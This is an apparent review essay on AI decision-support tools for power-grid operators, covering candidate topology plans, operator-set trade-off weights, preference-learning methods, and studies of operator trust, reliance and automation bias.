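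This moves part of the judgement from a busy evening to a discussion with more time, which seems sensible for equipment that can black out a region. But the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list. Viebahn and colleagues do not report how much is lost this way, although it would be easy to estimate by running the full search on past days and comparing its best plans with the best on the list.

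A compromise would be to keep several short lists for different kinds of weather. Operators could learn a dozen topologies for windy days and a dozen for calm ones. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* proposes something similar, a small selection of topologies for different combinations of wind and demand, so that operators avoid the risks of working out new ones in real time.

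Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new in-house platform has made TenneT's standard security calculations at least ten times faster. If GridOptions sped up as much, it could search for new plans every evening, but operators would still need as long to understand them.

### Eight operators try it

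In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator answered questions about trust and worked through 11 small tasks in an individual session in the control room. Three returned for a second session, where they carried out broader tasks in their own way and then rated the tool's usability and their workload. The researchers chose two of the three because they had done very well in the first session, and the third, who had done less well, for comparison.

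| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. The three who rated usability gave high marks to every positive statement except the one that the tool was well integrated, which they rated 3 or 4 out of 5.

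In the second session, all three operators worked in almost the same order. They looked at the default plan and found the overloaded hours, then the overloaded lines. If they needed a remedy, they added the other plans to the table, examined them in the same way, and then opened the substation drawings to see the exact switches. Sometimes they skipped the drawings because they already knew which switches a plan involved, a familiarity that a fixed list should produce.

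These are good results for an interface, but they are weak evidence about the quality of decisions. Task success measured whether operators could navigate the software, which a person can do perfectly while still picking a poor plan. The study did not test the same operators without GridOptions for comparison. The usability and workload scores come from three people, two of whom the researchers had selected for their skill.

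The most important gap is that no test gave operators poor options, as Viebahn and colleagues point out. A follow-up could give operators a list based on a faulty forecast, or one in which every plan has a serious flaw, to test whether they reject it. It could also put them under time pressure, since Viebahn and colleagues think stress might change the results.

In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) describes spending two half-shifts in a TenneT control room, where operators worked with six screens each and a shared wall of displays. They moved constantly between separate systems for alarms, forecasts, electricity prices, maintenance and weather. The GridOptions tool was one more system to consult, and operators compared its plans with their own judgement.

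NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, compared topology tools and found their user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms.

### Evidence for and against each option

Viebahn and colleagues describe GridOptions as a form of *evaluative AI*, a term from a 2023 paper by Miller. Evaluative AI gives evidence for and against several options and leaves a person to weigh it, whereas much decision software makes one recommendation for the person to accept or reject. Viebahn and colleagues argue that the evaluative approach makes better use of operators' expertise and makes them less likely to trust the software too much or too little, though their study did not test that effect.

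In the grid example, a tool that recommends candidate B gives the operator an instruction to split a substation at noon. An evaluative tool shows that B lowers the loading from 118% to 104% with two topology changes, while C lowers it to 96% but needs five. An operator who knows that storms are coming can see how much further the extra switching would reduce the loading, and one who has already planned some redispatch can see that B is probably enough.

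GridOptions fits this description fairly well because it shows each plan's benefits and drawbacks side by side in one table. However, the table includes only what the software calculates. The 2024 description lists voltage problems and dynamic stability as possible extensions, not as objectives of the first version. A plan could therefore look excellent because the table omits its most serious drawback.

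The evidence also depends on the forecast. Koster describes an incident in which the load on part of the grid rose to 110% and then 120%, although the forecast had shown no overload there. The operator tested two switching options in the control system, but neither was good enough. To gain time, the operator isolated a section of the grid, temporarily giving up protection against a further failure, and then arranged redispatch. The cause turned out to be a facility that had declared no production for that period but was producing 70 megawatts. A list of plans based on the forecast would have contained no remedy chosen for this overload, because the forecast did not include it.

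Operators in such situations form an idea and test it. GridOptions gives them little help with that because it only proposes plans, and an operator with a different plan has to test it in another system. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) still describes the tool this way, so the published work shows no later deployed version that lets operators steer the search.

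In one scenario for the proposed interface, an operator notices that most of the good plans use the same configuration at one substation. The operator fixes that configuration and asks for a new search for a second substation to add to the plan. The result is a layered plan, with one action to take now and another to hold ready in case the overload grows.

How the operator searches for plans depends on the time available. A day ahead, when forecasts disagree, the operator asks for plans for two of them, tests each set on the other forecast and looks for a plan that works for both. After a sudden failure, the operator limits the search to one region and a few minutes, and needs only one workable plan. The proposed screen also lets operators pin plans and watch whether they stay effective as new forecasts arrive.

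This would make better use of what operators know, but it could narrow their choice. Once an operator fixes a substation, every new plan will use it, even if the best remedy is elsewhere. Continuing to show a few plans from an unrestricted search would help prevent that.

No operator has tested the interface. Koster showed mock-ups to two experts from the project, who found the idea promising and feasible. One of them, the tool's lead engineer, questioned whether operators need so much control, since a search with the right constraints should ideally do a perfect job on its own. But the earlier example of a maintenance crew suggests that engineers can't write down every constraint in advance, because some are known only to people in the control room, and only on the day.

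In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) present a prototype in which experts' feedback guides the search for topologies.

### Summarising a policy through examples

GridOptions can show a whole plan in a table, but the same table for a neural policy would cover only one forecast day. So people have to learn about the policy from examples, and someone has to decide which ones to show.

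Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed summaries for teams of simulated robots that put out fires, rescue people or move goods, each following its own learned policy. The method records which tasks each robot completes and in what order, then combines the records into one diagram. If one robot does task A and then helps with C, while another does B and then helps with C, the diagram shows that A and B both come before C and that two robots share C. It leaves the order of A and B open because the records don't determine it.

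The researchers tested these summaries with 20 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each summary showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, how often each plan occurred, a table of which robots did which tasks, and rules about the order of tasks. The same people also used an older style of summary, with a separate flowchart for each robot. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts.

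Their opinions changed much less than their scores. They rated the new summaries slightly higher for completeness, but their satisfaction, trust and sense of how well they understood the robots did not differ significantly. Asking operators whether they like a control-room tool may therefore not show how much it helps them.

Boggess and colleagues think the flowcharts could mislead because they show each robot's most likely behaviour separately. The same could happen on a grid. For example, a policy might split only substation X on 40% of days, only substation Y on another 40%, and both on the remaining 20%. Each substation is split on 60% of days, so an operator reading separate summaries could conclude that the policy usually splits both, when it does so on only 20% of days.

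In a second study, 21 people read short answers to questions about when the robots do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. The answers separated what must happen from what may happen. For example, task A must be complete before two robots can do C, and B may also need to be complete. People predicted the robots' behaviour better with these answers than with answers that left out the uncertain conditions. Operators could use the same distinction to tell whether we know that a policy always rejoins the substation by evening, or only that it did so in the runs we looked at.

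The participants were not control-room operators, and they answered questions about one set of policies rather than choosing between several. The robots lived in small simulated worlds with clear tasks, whereas a power grid has continuously changing loads. The studies show that a good summary can help people understand learned behaviour, but not that it would help an operator select a better policy.

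A short summary can also leave out most of what happens. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so three examples would cover only three runs. Many of the differences may be trivial, since the number of connecting lines took only six values across the diagrams, but a viewer could not know that from three examples.

Quality-diversity selection is also harder for policies than for plans. GridOptions can group plans by substation because each plan specifies which substations it will switch. A policy might switch one substation on windy days and another on calm days, so it doesn't fit in a single group. Mone and colleagues' method addresses part of this problem by flagging policies that score alike but behave differently. Designers could use it to keep both such policies on the list, and to drop one when two policies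 behave almost identically.

An operator would still need to see how the candidate policies differ. One way is to run them all on the same few days, such as a calm day, a windy day and a day with a line failure, and show the resulting plans in a table like the one in GridOptions. Any difference between the rows would then come from the policies, not the weather. The choice of days would matter as much as the choice of policies, because two policies that act alike on all three days could act differently on a fourth.

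## How operators state their priorities

An operator can compare five candidate policies directly. With dozens of candidates, or one neural network that accepts any weighting of the objectives, it is quicker to tell the software what matters and look only at the candidates that fit. Operators can set their priorities with a control, such as a slider between redispatch and switching, or let the software infer them from answers to questions about examples.

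### One number for redispatch and switching

The Vienna company enliteAI won a grid-control competition in 2022 with software that pairs a learned policy for topology changes with a conventional optimiser for redispatch. The software normally uses whichever remedy lowers the heaviest line load more, or both if neither is enough. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, by the company's researchers, adds a number, α, that an operator can set from 0 to 1. At 0 the software uses only redispatch, and at 1 it uses only topology changes. At a low setting in between, it changes the topology only when that works much better than redispatch. Changing α doesn't require retraining the policy, because α only affects how readily the software uses the policy's suggestions.

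The researchers tried five settings on a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. They split 52 weeks from an imagined 2050 into days and kept the roughly 245 with congestion. In the table, congestion is a percentage of what would occur if nobody acted. Switching and redispatch are percentages of their levels at α = 1 and α = 0.

| Setting | Congestion left | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
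| No action | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| α = 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| α = 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.82% | 95.71% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.59% | 20.38% |
| α = 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.61% | 3.35% |
| α = 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

At 0.5, the software needed about 20% of the redispatch and left less congestion than redispatch alone. Going from 0.75 to 1 doesn't seem worthwhile, since it saves the last 3% of the redispatch but leaves 14 times as much congestion.

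Redispatch responds very unevenly to α. Raising α from 0 to 0.25 cuts redispatch by about 4 percentage points, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts it by another 75. An operator who wanted to halve redispatch would have to search for the right setting between 0.25 and 0.5. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the best setting may depend on the type of congestion, the time of year, the grid and the operator. They recommend having several plans available for the coming day.

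On one simulated summer day, the heaviest line load would, without any action, have passed 100% at eight in the morning and approached 120% by about half past nine. At the intermediate setting of α = 0.5, the software responded at eight by switching, and at about half past nine it added a moderate amount of redispatch, while the switching-only version kept changing the topology. Over the day, the mixed version used about 60% less redispatch than the redispatch-only version and about 80% less switching than the switching-only version.

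No operators took part, so the study demonstrated the control without testing how well people use it. The researchers expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would skip topology changes that help only a little. The table leaves out N-1 loading, which operators consider when planning.

### The same plans with the wrong forecast

The researchers also made switching-only plans for the original forecast and applied them to four altered versions of the weather. Wind supplied about a quarter of the power on this grid. One version had 10% more wind power everywhere, and another had 10% less. The third had 25% more in the east and 25% less in the west, and the fourth had the reverse. For each overload, the researchers compared the heaviest line load under the plan with the heaviest load if nobody acted.

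More than 75% of the actions still helped, although some would have needed extra redispatch to fully solve the problem. A small share were much worse than doing nothing and caused potentially disastrous overloads. A few of these failures occurred even when the forecast was right, but wrong forecasts led to many more, and often larger ones.

So an operator who raises α to save money may also accept a small risk of a severe overload, which the table doesn't show. We don't know how large that risk is at α = 0.5, for example, because the test covered only plans without redispatch. The researchers propose adding a similar check to their live assistant, which ranks possible remedies within three seconds and waits for an operator to test and confirm one. The day-ahead plans need such a check at least as much, since they depend on older forecasts.

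### A setting that staff can change at Pinterest

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable control in live use at Pinterest, a website where people save images. For each request, ranking software predicts how the user would respond to about 2,000 items and combines the predictions into one score per item. A learned policy sets two of the weights in that score, choosing from 49 combinations. As at DoorDash, software sets the weights case by case, but Pinterest's staff can change the overall balance after training.

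They can do so because the network makes two separate predictions for each combination of weights: the chance that the user saves a Pin, Q_save, and the chance that the user sees Pins related to another Pin, Q_related. The software picks the combination with the highest value of

α · Q_related + (1 − α) · Q_save

Staff change α in a configuration file, and can change it back just as easily.

To show staff what each setting would do, the engineers give randomly chosen weights to 1.25% of requests. They then go through these records for each of 25 settings, keep the requests in which the random weights happened to match what that setting would have chosen, and average the results. Staff see the outcome as a table and a graph. Zhou and colleagues tested three of the settings for two weeks, each on 1% of the traffic to the site's home feed. The figures are changes relative to Pinterest's usual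 fixed weights:

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, actual | Related Pins, predicted | Related Pins, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The predictions ranked the settings correctly, so staff could tell which way to move α. They were less reliable about the size of the effect, and at α = 0.21 a predicted gain turned out to be a tiny loss. Zhou and colleagues emphasise correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and actual changes, but each comes from only three points, and a correlation can be high even if every prediction is too optimistic. This happened in a second test, which used different settings for three groups of users. For the least active group, the correlation was 0.93, even though one setting was predicted to raise saves by 3.12% and instead lowered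 them by 1.42%.

The second test also showed that similar values of α can have different effects on different groups of users. A setting of 0.17 favoured saves among the least active users, while 0.18 was the setting that most favoured related Pins among casual users. If the effect of α varies this much between groups of users on one website, a grid operator shouldn't assume that 0.5 has the same effect on a windy day as on a calm one.

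Grid companies would have to adapt the design before using it. Pinterest's software treats every request separately, so its predictions for one request do not depend on later choices. On a grid, the benefit of splitting a substation at noon depends on the policy's later actions that day, which change with α. The neural network would have to learn the effects of each setting of α during training, for example by taking the weights as an input. Zhou and colleagues also say that one number is not enough for three or more goals, and TenneT has at least four.

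### Inferring priorities from a choice

Some operators would struggle to put any number on their priorities. Zintgraf and colleagues argue that people find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to score each one, and that their preferences are more consistent than their scores, which can change with mood.

Software can work backwards from such a choice to the priorities behind it. Take policies A = (10, 2) and C = (7, 7) from the earlier training example, where higher values are better, and suppose the operator judges them by a weighted sum. The weight w on the first objective is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the software starts by treating these as equally likely. It also allows for mistakes, by assuming that the operator usually prefers the policy with the higher score but sometimes doesn't, especially when the scores are close. The *logistic function* expresses this:

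P(prefers C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of C − score of A))

The operator now says C is better. The software multiplies the starting probability of each weight by the chance that an operator with that weight would give this answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of C | Chance of preferring C | New probability of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
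| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An operator with a weight of 0.8 ought to prefer A, so choosing the other option makes that weight much less likely. The software doesn't rule it out, because the operator may have made a mistake. The scale of the scores determines how far one answer moves the probabilities. If all the scores were ten times as large, the same answer would practically eliminate 0.8. Designers therefore have to choose a scale that matches how reliably operators answer.

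### Choosing the next question

Operators have little time for questions, so the software should ask only those that could change its recommendation. *Interactive Thompson sampling*, an algorithm from 2017, does this by drawing two weights at random, using the current probabilities, and finding the best policy for each. It asks the user to compare the two policies only if they differ.

If policy B = (3, 9) is added to the example, B is best when the weight is 0.2, C when it is 0.5, and A when it is 0.8. With the new probabilities, the two draws lead to the same policy 42% of the time. They lead to a question about B and C 39% of the time, about A and B 11%, and about A and C 8%. If the operator then prefers C to B, the probabilities of the three weights become about 0.29, 0.52 and 0.18, and C becomes the software's best guess.

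In its original setting, the algorithm learns about the options and the user together. *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function* (Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an ambulance service that tries out deployment strategies that differ in response time, fuel cost and stress on drivers. The algorithm uses one option at each step and records the results. A grid company would presumably want to do this trial and error in a simulator.

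Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024), in *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification*, consider a user who will answer only a fixed number of questions. Asking too early can waste a question on options whose results are still uncertain, so their method plans when to ask each one. It found the best option significantly more often than methods that ask at regular intervals.

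### Preferences that no weights can describe

Suppose the operator needs at least 8 on the first objective and therefore prefers policy D = (8, 5) to both A and C. As the training example showed, no weight is consistent with both answers. Starting again from equal probabilities, the software would assign the three weights probabilities of about 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28. It treats two sensible answers as nearly random mistakes, and its best estimate of the weight is 0.5, so it recommends C.

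Roijers and colleagues tested this problem with five options, three of which are not dominated: (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4). Their simulated user multiplies the two values, so the balanced option is worth 1 on the paper's scale and the lopsided ones about 0.56. A weighted sum can never select the balanced option, because even with equal weights it scores 0.4 and the other two score 0.5. Interactive Thompson sampling assumes weighted sums, and it kept choosing badly however many questions it asked.

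Their replacement, GUTS, models the user's *utility*, the value that the user places on a result, without assuming a formula. It uses a *Gaussian process*, which gives every possible result an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. Each answer changes the estimates for the two results that the user compared, and for similar results too. The *kernel* determines how much information two results x and x′ share:

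k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2θ)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the results, and θ sets how far information spreads. With θ = 5, D shares 0.61 with C, 0.27 with A and 0.02 with B. An answer about C therefore gives the software quite a lot of information about D, and one about B gives it almost none.

GUTS also never queries the user about an option that is worse than another on every objective, because the answer is obvious, and it queries the user about two options only once their measured results differ by more than chance. It found the balanced option in the five-option test. Roijers and colleagues then tested it on random problems with 20 options and two objectives, and made the simulated user wait between answers. After 500 steps, they measured *regret*, the total utility lost by not using the best option from the start. The last column compares this regret with that of an algorithm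 given the user's utility in advance.

| Steps between answers | Number of questions | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 100% | 16.9% |
| At least 5 | 42.8% | 29.8% |
| At least 10 | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| At least 20 | 14.6% | 41.2% |

The algorithm still learned most of what it needed with about one-seventh of the questions. However, these results are averages over only five random problems, and the gap grew with four or six objectives. When Roijers and colleagues made the simulated user's answers much less reliable, a series of wrong answers led GUTS to a worse option in 3 of 20 runs. Its uncertainty then increased, it asked more questions, and it returned to the best option in two of those three runs before they ended.

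### Ranking instead of comparing pairs

If the user only ever compares the winner of each pair with a new option, their choices may never show how the losing options compare with each other. Zintgraf and colleagues tried to get more information from each new option. Their ranking method has the user place each new option in a list with all the earlier ones, while their clustering method has the user pick one best option and sort the rest into groups.

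The software chooses each new option by *expected improvement*. It calculates how much better than the current favourite an option is likely to be, counting any worse result as zero. This favours options that look good and options whose value is uncertain. The software also starts by assuming that the user cares equally about all objectives. In tests, this assumption sped up the search but led to worse final results if kept throughout, so the researchers had the software drop it after five questions.

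With simulated users and five objectives, ranking and clustering found better options than pairs did, and found them faster, especially when the users made many mistakes. In an online study with 50 people, however, all three methods led to choices of similar quality. Each participant chose between invented job offers that differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. Participants followed a written description of a character instead of their own priorities, so that the researchers could calculate how good each choice was. In one minute, they answered about 15 questions with pairs but only 8 to 10 with the other methods. More of them felt that the software understood them when they compared pairs, yet most preferred ranking. Clustering was unpopular, which surprised the researchers.

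Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then tried pairs and ranking on a real problem. For one of the city's busiest areas, traffic software had simulated two hours of rush hour with 256 combinations of signal settings. Seventy-five of these were undominated on 11 objectives, which measured delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. The experts stopped when they were satisfied:

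| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Pairs | Ranking |
| Questions about pairs | 22, in 4 min 6 s | 20, in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8, in 1 min 43 s | 12, in 6 min 14 s |
| Preferred method | Ranking | Ranking |

These times are short enough for day-ahead planning. The two experts arrived at the same signal setting by ranking, but at different settings by comparing pairs. The change of method alone must therefore have changed the result for at least one of them. Nobody knows which setting was better, since the experts' true priorities were unknown. The agreement under ranking is encouraging, but two people are too few to show that ranking is more reliable.

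The 11 objectives may also have been too many. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) limit their tests to five because, they say, people cannot meaningfully compare whole options on more.

### Comparisons under stated weights

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) takes the weights as known and estimates the rewards. A teacher sees two short recordings of behaviour and a set of weights, and chooses the recording that is better under those weights. The method fits its reward estimates to these choices with the same logistic function as above. It then trains one network that accepts any weights, so an operator could, for example, give more weight to cost when electricity is expensive.

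On a simulated energy store, where the goal was to keep down both electricity costs and the number of discharges, this network achieved a higher average score than one trained on the true rewards. It also did better on a simulated motorway. But a script, not a person, answered every question, and it calculated the answers from the true rewards, so they contained no information that the rewards lacked. The advantage probably came from smoother training, which is also how Mu and colleagues explain the motorway result.

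The script also answered far more questions than an operator would. In each round of feedback, it compared 300 pairs of recordings under 10 sets of weights, which makes 3,000 answers. A person who needed five seconds for each would take more than four hours per round. The questions are also hard because an operator has to think in weights to say which of two days is better if loading counts for 0.7 and switching for 0.3. Asking about examples was supposed to avoid that. The method seems better suited to engineers designing rewards than to operators stating priorities.

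### When the operator cannot choose

All these methods assume that the user will prefer one option or call the two equal. But an operator might reasonably say that one plan is safer, the other is cheaper, and they cannot tell which is better. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note that software usually discards such answers as if the person were being irrational. They add "incomparable" as a fourth possible answer and treat it as evidence that the objectives conflict.

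In the model, operators are more likely to call two options incomparable as the differences between them become more uneven. C is 3 worse than A on the first objective and 5 better on the second. With one plausible choice of the model's constants, an operator would call them incomparable about 54% of the time and prefer C about 27% of the time. The operator would prefer (7, 7) to (4, 4), which is worse on both objectives, about 88% of the time.

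Letting operators answer that they can't choose makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with sensible behaviour in extreme cases can keep convexity, the mathematical property that guarantees a simple search will find the best fit. For a control room, this difficulty may be worth accepting. If an operator can't choose between two plans, the software should keep both on the list rather than force an answer and learn a priority the operator does not have.

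### Weights that mislead

Operators can misread a weight even if the software applies it correctly. If engineers switch line loading from a percentage to a fraction, the same weight counts for a hundredth as much. Weights also cannot enforce a strict order of objectives, as *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. However much weight an operator puts on avoiding overloads, a large enough saving in switching can still outweigh a small overload.

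Hayes and colleagues recommend choosing between results instead of guessing weights. Engineers could run enliteAI's software on tomorrow's forecast at 20 settings of α and label each plan with its redispatch, switching and remaining congestion. The operator would then pick a plan by its results, without needing to know which α produced it. Strict requirements could be limits, such as no line loaded above 100%, that remove plans from the list before anyone compares the rest.

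Separate results also make it easier to find out why an operator disagrees with the software. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. From a single score, its owner might learn only that swerving would have been worse by 3.451 points. From separate scores, the owner might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percentage points. Engineers should correct the prediction if the owner thinks the robot overestimates this risk, or the priorities if the owner would accept the risk to save the vase. Similarly, an operator who rejects a plan may doubt the loading it forecasts or may dislike the amount of switching.

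Inferred priorities are harder to check, because a Gaussian process has no weights to read. Quadt and colleagues instead use a *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no rules. Suppose three plans need two, four and eight topology changes, and the operator prefers four to two, four to eight, and two to eight. The software picks the dividing line that best separates preferred plans from rejected ones. A line at six changes puts the preferred plan on the same side in two of the three comparisons and doesn't separate the plans in the third, so it scores 2/3. A line at three changes also separates the plans in two comparisons, but the preferred plan is above the line in one and below it in the other. These cancel out, so the line scores 0. The software divides the plans at six first and then at three. The resulting tree ranks plans with three to six changes first, then those with fewer than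 three, then those with more than six.

An operator can read this and object. Perhaps the plan with eight changes was unattractive only because it involved a substation with a maintenance crew. In that case the tree has learned a false rule about switching, and the operator can tell the engineers before the rule affects tomorrow's list.

### Priorities that change

An operator may tolerate a lot of switching on a quiet night but very little during a storm, when a faulty switch would be harder to handle. Mu and colleagues assume that a preference between two pieces of behaviour stays the same at all times, though they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may not hold in practice. The Gaussian processes above also take only an option's results as input, so an answer given on the quiet night would count in full during the storm.

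If a network accepts any priority weights, the operator can enter new ones without retraining it, but somebody still has to notice that the old weights no longer apply. One option is to keep a separate set of priorities for each kind of day, as Pinterest keeps separate settings for groups of users. The operator could check the active set at the start of each shift.

The software could also gradually discount old answers. After the choice between A and C, the three weights had probabilities of 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10. If the software moved these probabilities halfway back towards equal overnight, they would start the next day at about 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22. The weight favoured by the operator's earlier answers would still be the most probable, but it would take less evidence to change that.

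People also work out what they want while they answer questions. *Preference Construction* (2025) treats questioning as a way to build preferences as well as uncover them. It keeps a range of preference models, with a probability for each, instead of settling on one after a few answers. This matters most at the beginning, when an operator who has seen only two plans may not yet know what they would give up by choosing the alternatives.

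### A list that shrinks to past choices

Software that learns an operator's preferences will propose more plans that match them. The operator can choose only from the plans it shows, so each new choice seems to confirm those preferences. If operators have always chosen plans that split the same substation, the software may stop proposing any others, and nobody will find out that a different split has become better since a new line opened.

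Software that asks the operator questions only when its guesses about their priorities disagree can be slow to detect that those priorities have changed. Once interactive Thompson sampling gives one weight a probability of 0.97, its two draws will match at least 94% of the time, so it will rarely ask anything. This is efficient if the operator's priorities are stable.

Quadt and colleagues try to keep the search from narrowing too early. Their software first looks for candidates across the whole Pareto front, then alternates between asking the operator questions and searching the region the operator seems to prefer. It also keeps an archive of varied candidates from the entire front, twice as large as the group it is working on. The archive supplies candidates from outside the preferred region for comparison. If the operator's answers begin to favor another region, the software adds the archived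 candidates back into the search instead of starting again.

The method was tested with 50 artificial decision-makers on each problem, using between 8 and 20 questions in total. Its final list contained the decision-maker's favourite candidate more often than the lists from two existing methods did, but its candidates were slightly worse on average. That trade-off suits an operator who will pick just one plan.

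The archive is useful only if the operator sees plans from it. A control-room tool could reserve two or three places on every list for archived plans and mark them as outside the operator's usual preferences. A button could also clear the learned priorities and show the full range of plans again, which would be useful when a new operator takes over the desk.

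## Whether operators make a real choice

Software that infers priorities from operators' past choices treats those choices as deliberate. If an operator was in a hurry and took the plan at the top of the list, the software learns a preference the operator doesn't hold. The mistake is hard to spot afterwards because the log records only which plan the operator approved.

A real choice should depend on what the operator knows and wants. An operator who knows that a maintenance crew is working at a substation should choose differently from one who doesn't, and both should turn down a dangerous plan even if it comes first on the list. Researchers can test for this, but most studies have measured how often people accept the software's advice, which is easier.

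### Three operators who accept 95 suggestions

Suppose a tool's first suggestion is right in 90 of 100 cases. Three operators each accept 95 of the 100 suggestions:

| Operator | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Errors caught | Good suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88 | 7 | 3 of 10 | 2 |
| Second | 90 | 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Third | 85 | 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 |

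All three operators have an acceptance rate of 95%, but the second caught half of the errors and the third caught none. The rate also doesn't show whether the first operator improved on the tool. The tool alone would be right 90 times. With the first operator, the number of correct decisions is 88 plus however many of the five rejected cases the operator solves, so it could be anywhere from 88 to 93.

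The goal is usually called *appropriate reliance*. Méndez and Thraves, who built the Formula 1 tool, describe it as following correct recommendations and using one's own judgement when the software is likely to be wrong. Measuring it takes at least two numbers: the share of right suggestions the operator accepts (98% for the first operator) and the share of wrong ones the operator rejects (30%). An operator can score perfectly on one of them simply by accepting or rejecting everything.

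The second number is difficult to measure because good tools make few mistakes. If a tool is wrong on one day in a hundred, an operator sees three or four errors a year. Researchers therefore need to plant errors in a simulator. They need many, because an operator who catches 3 out of 10 could have a true detection rate between about 7% and 65%.

Accepting every proposal can still be better than deciding without help. In the Formula 1 review, on the laps where the choice clearly mattered, always following the policy would have gained about 5.1 championship points and lost about 1.2 compared with the teams' decisions. A strategist could have avoided losing those 1.2 points, but only by knowing when to disagree.

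A choice among several plans often has no single right answer. In the first grid example, preferring plan B to plan C is a matter of priorities. But D is simply worse than B, so picking it is a mistake unless the operator has some other reason, such as a maintenance crew. Researchers could add plans like D to the list. They could also tell operators halfway through that a storm is coming and see whether anyone's choice changes.

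### Bias, complacency and lost practice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Complacency* is a gradual loss of attention to a system that usually works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on both. It also discusses *anchoring*, which makes people more likely to agree with a software decision if they see it before forming their own.

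Their main concern is AI agents that keep asking users to approve the next step. Users get tired and stop paying close attention to what they approve. A grid operator who approves one plan each evening doesn't face such frequent requests, but some railway dispatchers may. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, the German assistant delivers recommendations every minute.

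Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when they have to step in. An operator who has spent three years picking from prepared plans may struggle to devise one when the forecast is badly wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with the software already in place may never acquire the skill. Much of their recent evidence comes from writing and programming, so it's unclear how fast this would happen in a control room.

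The effect of difficulty is also unclear. In thesis experiments on high-stakes decisions, Zhang found that lay users were especially prone to rely too much on AI recommendations when decisions were hard, and after using the AI repeatedly. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), however, reports that ambulance dispatchers used an automatic assignment system less when an emergency was complex, although help with complex cases is a major reason for having such systems. Perhaps the dispatchers, unlike the lay users, had their own method to fall back on. Using the system less doesn't mean that they made better decisions, though.

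### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The best evidence from professionals concerns air traffic control. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, a controller has to separate them, usually by turning one. There are several safe ways to do this, and controllers differ in which they prefer.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested 16 professional controllers in simulations where only some of the suggested solutions to a conflict matched the controller's own way of solving it. Controllers accepted matching suggestions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

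TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that controllers rejected 61 of 256 matching suggestions (23.8%), even though each was a disguised replay of what that controller had done earlier. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the controller has found a fault.

To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers the same conflict four times (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. But if we ignore which aircraft they turned, 11 were consistent. Seven always steered it behind the other aircraft, and four always steered it in front. Whether a suggestion "matches" a controller's style therefore depends on whether researchers define style by which aircraft turns and in which direction, or by whether it passes behind or in front of the other.

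Nine trainees then accepted 26 of the 36 suggestions they received. They accepted 14 of the 18 that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, and some of them agreed that they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with.

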